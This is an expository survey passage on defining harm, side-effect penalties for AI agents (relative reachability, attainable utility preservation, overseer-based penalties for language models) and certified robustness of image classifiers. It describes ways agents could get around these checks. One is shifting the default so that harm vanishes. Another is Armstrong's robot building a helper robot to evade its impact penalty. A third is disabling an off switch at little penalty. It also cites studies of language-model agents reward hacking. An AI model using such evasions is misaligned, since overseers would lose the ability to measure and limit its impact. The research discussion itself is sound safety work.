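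With the model's fitted values, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Roughly four patients in 1,000 do worse than they would have done untreated, by a little over a point on average. So the 90 per cent is a share of a very small quantity, and it matters only if λ is very large. The harm figure also assumes that the random part of a patient's symptoms would have been the same at either dose. No trial can check this, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it.

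### Each side's counterexamples

The two groups have tested each other's definitions. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is much worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues argue that the definition from Richens and colleagues gives zero harm here, because following the guidelines is the natural default action. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and that the sensible one here is no treatment. Comparing with no treatment gives the right verdict, but whoever picks the comparison has to know beforehand what the verdict should be.

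Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object to "no treatment" as well, because a hospital that treats nobody then harms nobody. They measure harm from the default utility instead, which in this example they take to be that of a cured patient, and they compare each action with all the alternatives. On their figures treatment 2 harms 20 per cent of patients, since it kills them, and treatment 1 harms 16 per cent, the 0.2 × 0.8 who die but would have survived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that nobody does worse on treatment 1 than untreated, and that medicine usually describes such a drug as less effective, not as harmful. I think

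 that is closer to how people use the word.

The objection about treating nobody still has some force. When λ is below 3, Richens and colleagues' rule selects treatment 2 over no treatment, because 0.8 − 0.1λ is more than 0.5. When λ is above 3, it selects no treatment, even though treatment 2 raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent. The drug-dose experiment used values of λ up to 100.

Richens and colleagues offer several counterexamples of their own. In the most telling one, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. But AC2 allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot, and in that case the soldier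 lives if the officer attempts the rescue. So with any default that makes the shooting a harm, the officer counts as having harmed the soldier by staying on the bank. H3 doesn't help, because the soldier would have died either way.

This false inclusion comes from the same step that repaired the definition for Batman. In both cases, AC2 holds fixed the fact that a second threat never took effect. Doing so gives the right answer about the heart attack but the wrong one about the officer, and the definition has no condition that distinguishes the two cases.

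The default utility causes errors in both directions:

- Alice keeps her golf clubs, not knowing that Eve is about to rob Bob and that a club in his hand would have scared her off. For the robbery to count as harm, the default must be higher than Bob's utility after it. But then Alice harmed him too, by not giving him a club.
- Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up where he started, so if that is the default, H1 fails and the theft was harmless.

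Richens and colleagues can handle these cases, but they sometimes have to choose which causal paths to count. For example, a thief who takes $1 from Bob, and so prevents another thief from taking $2, seems to harm him, but someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture arguably doesn't harm the captive. The two stories have the same causal model, so they ignore the effect on the other thief but include the effect on the torturer. Beckers and colleagues object, fairly, that this gives the modeller another free choice. The expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, which they were still revising in 2026, repeats their objections to a default action but doesn't discuss the drowning soldier.

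### A cycle, and some recent uses

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, published a different kind of counterexample. With three treatments for tuberculosis, they found that B can be less harmful than A, and C less harmful than B, while C is more harmful than A. An invented case shows how such a cycle can arise. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, and higher numbers are better:

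| Patient type | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Of three types of patient, two do better on treatment B than on treatment A, two do better on C than on B, and two do better on A than on C. If the less harmful treatment is the one that leaves fewer people worse off, there is no least harmful treatment. Comparing every treatment with one fixed default avoids the cycle, because each treatment then gets a single number. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm by expected utility, which never produces cycles either but can't distinguish the treatment that kills a fifth of its patients from the one that kills none.

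Researchers have kept using the counterfactual comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies it to an AI's own beliefs and proves limits on how much harm the AI expects a decision to cause, given only its behaviour. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate, the proportion of people who do worse under an action that is better on average. Both definitions compare one action with another, as Richens and colleagues do, and neither includes a default utility.

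### When the system can move the default

Beckers and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the default open. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may really disagree about the default, and the definition makes that visible. This argument is good when a court or an ethics committee applies the definition after the event, but much weaker when an AI system must keep its measured harm low and its own actions affect the default.

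An example in *Quantifying Harm*, meant for a different purpose, shows how this could happen. A drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery would restore him to 1, with a small probability p of killing him. If the default is 1, the drug's harm is 0.5 and the surgery's is p, so surgery is less harmful. But once the patient has got used to the drug, Beckers and colleagues think 0.5 is a reasonable default. The drug's harm is then 0 and the surgery's is 0.5p, which they think reflects a sensible reluctance to gamble with a tolerable life. Yet a system could then make its own choice of the drug count as harmless by keeping patients on it for long enough. A default action defined as standard practice has the same weakness if the system helps to set that practice.

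A modeller's choices can also change whether the definition finds harm. If the car's designers leave out the option of alerting the driver, no comparison with that option can show strict harm. A rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out may have harmed her only if the model includes a gentler rescue. *Quantifying Harm* also allows a weighting that treats tiny probabilities as zero, to match the way people ignore the risks of driving. Because the weighting applies separately to each context in the model, a modeller who splits a one-in-a-thousand danger into a thousand contexts, each with a one-in-a-million chance, can make the danger vanish from the total.

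A system can do any of this without intending to, since training that rewards low measured harm also rewards moving the default. The obvious protection is to have people fix the model and the default in advance and prevent the system from changing either. Measures of an AI's side effects need a similar baseline. A proof that a system does no harm would hold only for the model and default that people had chosen.

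A fixed default can become outdated as people's circumstances change. Suppose a patient's utility is 0.5 when the default is set, and she later recovers to 0.9. Under H1, nothing that leaves her at 0.5 or above counts as harm, so the system could undo her whole recovery without breaking the rule. To prevent this, someone has to keep raising the default as she gets better.

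## Low impact: penalties for side effects and the ways around them

To define harm, someone has to say how well off each person ought to be. Some researchers have tried to avoid that question by defining "little change to the world" and penalising an AI system for any change beyond it. For example, the makers of a housekeeping robot can easily reward it for cleaning the dining room, but they can't list everything it must leave alone while it does so. A general penalty for side effects would cover the things they forgot.

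### Billions of measurements

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the goal of maximising

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. A very powerful AI told to filter spam could do so by shutting down the internet. If R works, it filters the messages and leaves the internet alone, although nobody told it to. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u, so that no amount of success at the task can pay for an enormous impact.

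They measure impact against a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they send the switch-on signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. They then describe each possible future by millions or billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is

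R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|.

Here V is one complete set of readings, and P(V | on) is its probability if the AI is on. Impact is low if knowing whether the AI was on makes little difference to anyone's predictions. If the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and so happens to swing a close election, that still counts as low impact, because nobody could have predicted the effect.

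This is an unusual way to deal with counterexamples, because none of the measurements has to capture anything important or even be precise. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on having many measurements, since an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. But the formula has a counterexample. Suppose a million sets of readings are equally likely without the AI, and a million entirely different sets are equally likely with it. None of the original sets can occur once the AI is present, yet the probability of each set has changed by only one in a million, so R is 0.000001. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would remove this flaw, and Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as only one of several options.

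Choosing μ is also hard. The designers could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be very narrow or may not exist. After a million harmless reductions, the next one could take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

Some tasks, such as deflecting an asteroid with a laser, require a large impact. For this task, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs that each work out one coordinate of the target. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other AI is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI's impact counts as low, but when both are on, the laser hits the asteroid. Several low-impact AIs might do great damage in a similar way. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a remedy for this, but they call it a patch and note that people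 stop patching an idea "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may be before it is safe.

### Counting the states still within reach

Later researchers defined impact for small simulated worlds, where a program can calculate it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built the penalty from two choices, a baseline state of the world and a measure of how far the actual state is from it. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times this distance. With a suitable β, the agent walks round a vase in its way, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

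The simplest distance depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It treats all irreversible acts alike, so an agent that has broken one vase has nothing more to lose by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, and the sum runs over every x in the set of states S. reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already at x, and it shrinks with every step the agent would need to get there. In an undiscounted version, it is the chance of ever reaching x. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, and a gain for one state doesn't cancel a loss for another.

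A world that contains only two vases, each whole or broken, has four possible states. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75. Relative reachability therefore improves on the simplest distance, which would be 1 in both cases.

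But the improvement fades as the damage grows. In a world of 100 vases, the penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − (1/2)^k. The first vase adds 0.5, and the other 99 together add slightly less. The eleventh adds under 0.0005, so once an agent has broken ten vases, the penalty again gives it almost no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value. This might help, but somebody would then have to say which states matter, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

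### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays a penalty for changing its ability to achieve them. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i, from state s onwards, if it now took action a. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

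R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Suppose the agent could later earn 10 points for one auxiliary goal and 6 for another if it did nothing now, and some action would change these figures to 7 and 8. The changes are 3 and 2, which add up to 5 out of a total of 16. Multiplying 5/16 by λ, which is 0.67 by default in their experiments, gives a penalty of about 0.21 for the action.

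The auxiliary goals can be random because Turner and colleagues expect an agent's abilities to achieve different goals to rise and fall together. A robot that breaks a factory's machines becomes worse at nearly every goal that involves the factory, including the correct goal that its designers failed to write down. If the robot preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals, it will probably still be able to pursue the correct one when the designers fix their mistake.

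The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects to be shut down can greatly increase its future abilities by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, the formula also penalises useful improvements. Even finishing a task can count as a huge impact. In these experiments, the episode ended when the agent reached its goal, so it could no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals. The formula treated this as a total loss of ability, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

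### The vase on the conveyor belt

Both measures depend heavily on the baseline. Using the starting state, an obvious choice, means penalizing the agent even for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that must keep the world close to its starting state may take the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

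One could instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a side effect, with a penalty of, say, one point per step. If the agent takes the vase off at step 2 and leaves it alone, it loses a point for each of the remaining 18 steps and finishes with 32. If the agent puts the vase back after collecting the reward, and the vase breaks three steps after the rescue, the agent loses only 3 points and finishes with 47, so it does better by letting the vase break.

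Turner and colleagues fixed this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent incurs one penalty for taking the vase off the belt. At the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase where it is, so the agent incurs no further penalty and has no reason to put it back.

This comparison misses delayed consequences. Putting a vase on a moving belt does no damage at first, and by the time the vase breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. Both groups therefore simulate two futures, one where the agent acts and then does nothing, and one where it does nothing from the start. Without these simulations, the penalty can be far too small. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. With their usual settings, the penalty for disabling the switch at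 the first step is 1 instead of 250, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the second.

The stepwise baseline can also fail. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash and the coffee would spill, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling the coffee. They suggest a better kind of inaction, such as following the road, but note that this is hard to define for every task.

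The stepwise baseline also incorporates the agent's own mistakes, much as a system that can lower the default utility can make harm disappear. If the agent knocks over a chair, the next comparison starts with the chair on the floor. The agent gains nothing by picking it up, and attainable utility preservation may penalize it for doing so. The never-acted baseline would encourage the agent to pick up the chair, for the same reason it encourages the agent to put back the vase. To tell the two cases apart, the designers would have to say which changes people want to keep.

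### Gridworlds and the Game of Life

The first experiments used worlds of a few squares. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. A hidden score, which the agent never saw, recorded whether it behaved as the designers wanted, with 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unsafe one. Besides the sushi and the vase, they tested a box that blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, and nothing can get it out again. With the discounted version of relative reachability, the agents did the following:

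| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Agent never acted | yes | no | yes |
| Inaction at each step | yes | yes | yes |

The last row is a weaker success than it appears, because an agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. In those two tests, the stepwise baseline mainly avoided trouble that other penalties had caused. The box test was the only one in which a penalty prevented damage the agent would otherwise have done, raising the score from 0 to nearly 1. The researchers also used the hidden score to choose β, which designers can't do without such a score.

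Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary goals. An agent with a perfect model of its world, planning nine steps ahead, got the best outcome in all five, but an agent that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

Real side effects can spread far beyond a few squares. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, called them "a large and unsolved problem" and introduced a harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells in the game live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can grow. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents to build or remove patterns in this game. The task reward ignored green cells, while the side-effect score measured how far those cells ended up from the pattern they would have formed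 without the agent. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from 100,000 steps of random exploration.

They compared the agents with others that used the same learning algorithm but had no penalty. In the easiest building task, agents using attainable utility preservation caused 28 per cent as many side effects as those without a penalty. In a version with more green cells, the agents caused 63 per cent as many and earned less reward. In a version where yellow cells appeared at random, the agents caused 39 per cent as many and earned 11 per cent more reward. In the removal task, the method prevented only a quarter of the side effects. A cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting value, did better in the removal task, but agents using it usually earned no reward when yellow cells kept appearing.

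These results show that the idea can work outside tiny grids, but the agents were tested on the same levels they trained on. The method was also sensitive to its settings. It performed poorly with four or eight auxiliary goals, which the researchers could not explain, and the agent stopped moving when the penalty was heavy enough.

### An agent that builds another agent

Attainable utility preservation measures what one particular agent can do. In February 2020, Stuart Armstrong argued that the agent could get around this measure by building a second agent. He imagined a robot that is rewarded when any robot presses a blue button. Its one auxiliary goal is to press a red button, so it is penalized for changing its own ability to reach that button. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot can proceed as follows.

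1. The robot assembles a second robot without legs. Its own path to the red button is as short as before, so it pays nothing.
2. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then to do whatever the first robot wants done.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the second robot on. During those two turns the second robot can't help or hinder it, so its measured ability still hasn't changed.
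4. From then on, the first robot does nothing. Its behaviour is now identical to the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

Simulating longer futures helps only in some versions. The second robot could preserve the first robot's ability while the first behaves as the simulation assumes, and act freely once the first deviates. If the simulation assumes that the first robot does nothing, and it actually does nothing, the second robot never gets to act freely. But the comparison then works much like the never-acted baseline, which has a different gap.

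Under that baseline, the first robot may have to keep away from the red button, because standing next to it would make the button too easy to press. The penalty counts only what the first robot could do, so the second robot can walk right past the button, provided that it wouldn't obey an order from the first to press it. The trick fails when the penalty is for losing ability. A robot that gives its only legs to an independent helper can no longer reach the red button, so it is penalised. Relative reachability, which penalises only losses, is therefore harder to get around under this baseline than attainable utility preservation. The billions of measurements are also harder to get around, because they describe the world rather than any agent's abilities.

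The companion post *Appendix* argues that a powerful second agent has many ways to fix the first agent's expected rewards and so keep the penalty very low. For example, it can stand ready to obey a request that the first agent never makes. Keeping the penalty low doesn't require a second agent, though. A robot that jams its own steering can't turn towards the red button, so it can pass close by without becoming any more able to press it.

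The designers could count the second robot's abilities as the first one's own, but they would then need a definition of a second agent. Armstrong's example of a boulder shows why that is difficult. If the robot rolls a boulder past the red button, physics determines the boulder's path just as a program determines the second robot's, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have done instead. The designers could also penalise any growth in ability, whoever gains it, but the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming more capable. One reader of Armstrong's argument thought that a robust measure would need built-in knowledge about its surroundings, including who is responsible for what. Another replied that simple measures already worked in complex environments. The SafeLife results support that reply for ordinary side effects, but the experiments did not include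 an agent that could build a capable helper.

Armstrong's examples are tiny, and a real system would have to spend resources on its helper while keeping many different abilities steady, which makes the trick harder. But the system only needs to incur a smaller penalty than it would have by doing the work itself, and a more capable system is more likely to find a way to do so.

### Penalties for language models

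Newer systems don't avoid side effects by default. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of the old gridworlds without telling them the goal or the rules. In the box world, every model's hidden score was lower than the reward it could see. GPT-5-mini averaged a hidden score of 34.8 and a visible reward of 41.2, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 22.8 and 32.3. Çağatan and Zhao put little emphasis on these gaps, and they didn't use a penalty, so the result doesn't show whether one would have worked.

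Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation for language models. They replaced the agent's abilities with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker language models. If q_i(a) is overseer i's score for an action and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

Δ(a) = Σ|q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|.

The system takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where U(a) is the main agent's score. After each step, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the designers will accept, and η controls the size of the change. With η and α both at 0.1, a step with the maximum harm raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless steps reverse the increase. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average of ℓ is no higher than α, whatever situations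 arise. The proof assumes that the default action is always safe and that every other action receives some penalty.

They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with ethical temptations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In ten 100-step runs of one game, the violation rate without a penalty was 21.5 per cent and the average reward was 54.0. With α at 0.10, the rate fell to 10.9 per cent and the reward to 49.0. Always taking the default action avoided all violations but earned only 35.0.

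This largely solves the old problem of choosing λ, and it may make Armstrong's trick harder. An overseer can object when a robot builds a second robot, even if the first robot's abilities stay the same, but only if the overseer understands what the first robot is building. The guarantee also depends on how a violation is defined. In the experiment, Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, and those counts determined both the default action and the measured harm. A harmful act that it failed to recognise would have counted as harmless. The limit applies to average harm over time, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

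*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalises one specific kind of harm instead of impact in general. In its experiments, language-model agents could do favours that damaged the work of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the harm rate in the trap cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. The researchers also tried an automatic check that showed agents which errors their earlier changes had caused. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do so, although such a check can report only the errors that its tests detect.

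## Image classifiers: a proved guarantee about the wrong notion of similarity

The evidence for side-effect penalties is mainly experimental. Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, can go further and prove that no small change to a given picture will alter the classifier's answer. The proofs are sound, but they rely on a definition of "small change" that has counterexamples of its own.

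### The cat and the guacamole

In 2013, two research groups independently reported that tiny changes to an input could make a classifier go wrong. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, gives an example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier identified a photograph of a tabby cat correctly, with 88 per cent confidence. After a change that people could hardly see, it identified the photograph as guacamole, with 99 per cent confidence. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. A trained classifier works as a definition of "cat" learned from examples, and the altered photograph is a false exclusion.

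Ideally, a classifier would give the same answer for any two pictures that look the same to people. Nobody has a formula for "looks the same to people", so researchers use a distance between pictures instead. A classifier f is ε-robust at a picture x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every picture x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The distance d is often the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If ε is 0.1, every pixel may change at once, but none by more than a tenth of the scale. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and at which it is ε-robust.

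Researchers often test robustness with attacks, programs that search for adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how defences commonly withstand the known attacks until someone develops a stronger one or tunes an old one better. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every picture within the limit, including those nobody has tried.

### A certificate from two scores

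Brau and colleagues explain how to get a certificate from a single run of the classifier. The classifier gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. Suppose we know a number L, the Lipschitz constant, such that changing every pixel by at most δ can't move any score by more than Lδ. The top score can then fall by at most Lδ while the runner-up rises by at most Lδ, so the answer stays the same as long as δ is less than

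(top score − second score) / 2L.

For example, suppose L is 2 and a picture of a 3 scores 3.0 as a "3" and 1.4 as a "5", the second-highest score. The certified distance is (3.0 − 1.4)/(2 × 2) = 0.4. If no pixel changes by more than 0.3, the score for "3" is still at least 2.4 and the score for "5" is at most 2.0.

Keeping L small is hard. A neural network is a chain of layers, and multiplying the layers' own constants gives a safe value for L. Ten layers that can each double a change give an L of 1,024, which would shrink the certified distance in the example to less than 0.001. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that can't enlarge a change, and train them to leave wide gaps between the scores. Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. It works with any classifier, but it needs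 many runs, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that mislabels a picture may provably give the same wrong label to every picture near it. The proofs also usually treat arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), accounting for rounding lowered the result by 27.2 percentage points in a test on photographs but only 1.16 in a test on handwritten characters.

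### Digits that changed within the limit

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found a more serious problem. They used MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, because it was then the only picture set on which classifiers had become strongly robust. Other researchers had built a digit classifier and proved that its robust accuracy on the test pictures was at least 87 per cent for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel.

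Tramèr and colleagues tried to change the digit people saw in a picture, rather than the classifier's answer. They altered 100 test pictures with a program and 50 by hand, always within the limit of 0.4. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered pictures. They all gave the same label for 98 of 100 unaltered pictures. At least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit for 37 per cent of the program's pictures and for 88 per cent of the handmade ones.

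The certified classifier kept the original label for 96 of the program's 100 pictures. It agreed with people on only 63 per cent of them (the paper's introduction gives 60 per cent) and on 12 per cent of the handmade ones, which is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. One of the researchers made the handmade pictures specifically to look like other digits, so the 12 per cent figure measures what a determined critic can find, not how often the classifier would fail in ordinary use.

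The proof correctly established that the classifier's answer would stay the same within the limit, and the answer nearly always did. But the claim of 87 per cent robust accuracy is true only if the right answer also stays the same. The proof does not cover what people see, so rechecking its steps would not have exposed the mistake.

A limit of 0.4 is also much larger than it sounds. Every pixel in a uniform mid-grey picture is 0.5, so every possible picture is within 0.5 of it. A classifier with a certificate of 0.5 for both a 3 and a 5 would have to label the grey picture as both digits. A limit of 0.4 avoids this contradiction but still allows changes that turn some digits into others.

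### Why a different limit isn't enough

Lowering the limit solves only part of the problem, because pixel distance can be small between images that look different and large between images that look the same. For example, sliding a digit slightly sideways can turn some pixels from black to white, which is the largest possible distance, yet everyone still sees the same digit.

Suppose a picture of a 3 is at a distance of 0.3 from the nearest picture of another digit and 0.35 from a second picture of a 3. A limit of 0.25 doesn't cover the second 3, so the classifier may mislabel it. A limit of 0.4 covers it, but also forces the classifier to label the other digit as a 3. Raising the limit therefore protects against more meaningless changes but also makes the classifier ignore more meaningful ones. People label both pictures correctly, so a classifier could in principle do so too, but no single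 limit on this distance can guarantee it.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. They tested several networks on the program's pictures in which people saw a new digit, this time made with a limit of 0.3. An undefended network gave the same label as people for 33 per cent of them, and a network trained to resist changes of that size did so for none. This test used only about 20 pictures, but agreement with people also fell across a series of networks trained to resist larger and larger changes.

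*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, shows how robustness can come from ignoring the picture. For example, a classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust but useless. A more realistic example is a classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. This removes most small changes in brightness, which makes the classifier very robust, but it may also make a 1 and a 4 identical even though people can easily tell them apart.

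Ordinary test scores didn't reveal the problem because the MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and pictures like the altered ones may never occur among them. A classifier can therefore recognise these digits by a crude feature. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, even after changes of 0.4. Like the test "small and black" for dogs, it works until the surroundings change. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the classifiers closer to people's judgments, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

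A better distance would remove the trade-off. For any picture of a 3, it would have to put every other picture of a 3 closer than any picture of something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying pictures perfectly:

- Given the distance, you could keep one example of each digit and label any new picture by its nearest example.
- Given a perfect classifier, you could set the distance between two pictures to 0 if their labels match and to 1 if they don't.

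So anyone who could define a perfect measure of similarity would already have a perfect classifier and wouldn't need the guarantee. But a rough distance measure with a low limit can still rule out errors like the guacamole example.

### Attack pictures that people get wrong

The same problem affects the main benchmark, CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 small test photographs of animals and vehicles. The attacker can usually change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3 per cent of its range. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that classified 73.71 per cent of the photographs correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which was a record at the time. From the results of many smaller training runs, they predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 per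 cent regardless of computing power, and that even reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

To understand this ceiling, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked photographs that the network had misclassified. The people got about 64 per cent right on average. The team judged 727 photographs invalid, because the labellers mostly couldn't recognise the original object. In 39 per cent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

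If people labelled all the other photographs correctly, they would score about 90 per cent on the whole benchmark, close to the predicted ceiling. To score much higher, a network would have to give labels that people no longer think are correct. The benchmark would then reward the same excessive stability as the digit certificate does.

The estimate is rough because the human study was small and the researchers were labelling pictures from their own experiment. Invalid photographs explain only part of the network's failures. With them removed, the network scores 79.49 per cent and people score 96.46 per cent, a gap of 17 points.

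### Robustness in 2026

The record has risen only slightly since then. The networks at the top of RobustBench, the most widely used ranking, were modified after training by a method introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared their accuracy with that of the best undefended networks. The newest network in the ranking dated from 2024.

| Pictures | Limit | Most robust network, under attack | Same network, unaltered pictures | Best undefended network, unaltered pictures |
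|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The last two columns overstate how much robustness reduces accuracy, because they compare networks of different designs. When Bunzel compared only networks of identical design, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

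Certified accuracy is lower still. The best result on CIFAR-10 in the *LipNeXt* (2026) comparison is 49.0 per cent at a limit of 108/255. That limit applies to the combined change across all pixels, so it is much stricter than letting every colour value change by 8/255.

Researchers still disagree about which distance to use. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) acknowledges that the usual distances model human perception imperfectly, but defends them because they define exactly which changes a classifier must resist. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists alternatives, including distances learned by a neural network. A learned distance may be closer to human judgment, but it is also a definition that can have counterexamples. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses two learned distances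 and warns that a low value doesn't show that the change is invisible to people.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines all the pictures that a network confidently accepts as, say, a cat. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, these pictures vary in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 independent ways, whereas real photographs of one kind of object vary in only about 20. The network makes a vast number of false inclusions, some of which look like pure noise to people. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of pictures, but even the most robust accepted far more than people would. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because people also recognise cats in drawings and grainy pictures, which ordinary photographs leave out.

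### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told alignment researchers that his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack rose steadily until 2020 and then levelled off. He also showed that some of the testing had been poor. One defence, published at a leading security conference, appeared to work perfectly in the original paper's test, but its accuracy under attack fell to 5 per cent after Carlini changed one character of the code.

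He said any five-year-old could solve the problem his field was stuck on. Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest this is too strong, since people also fail on some of the attacked photographs. But the 17-point gap on the valid photographs supports his main point.

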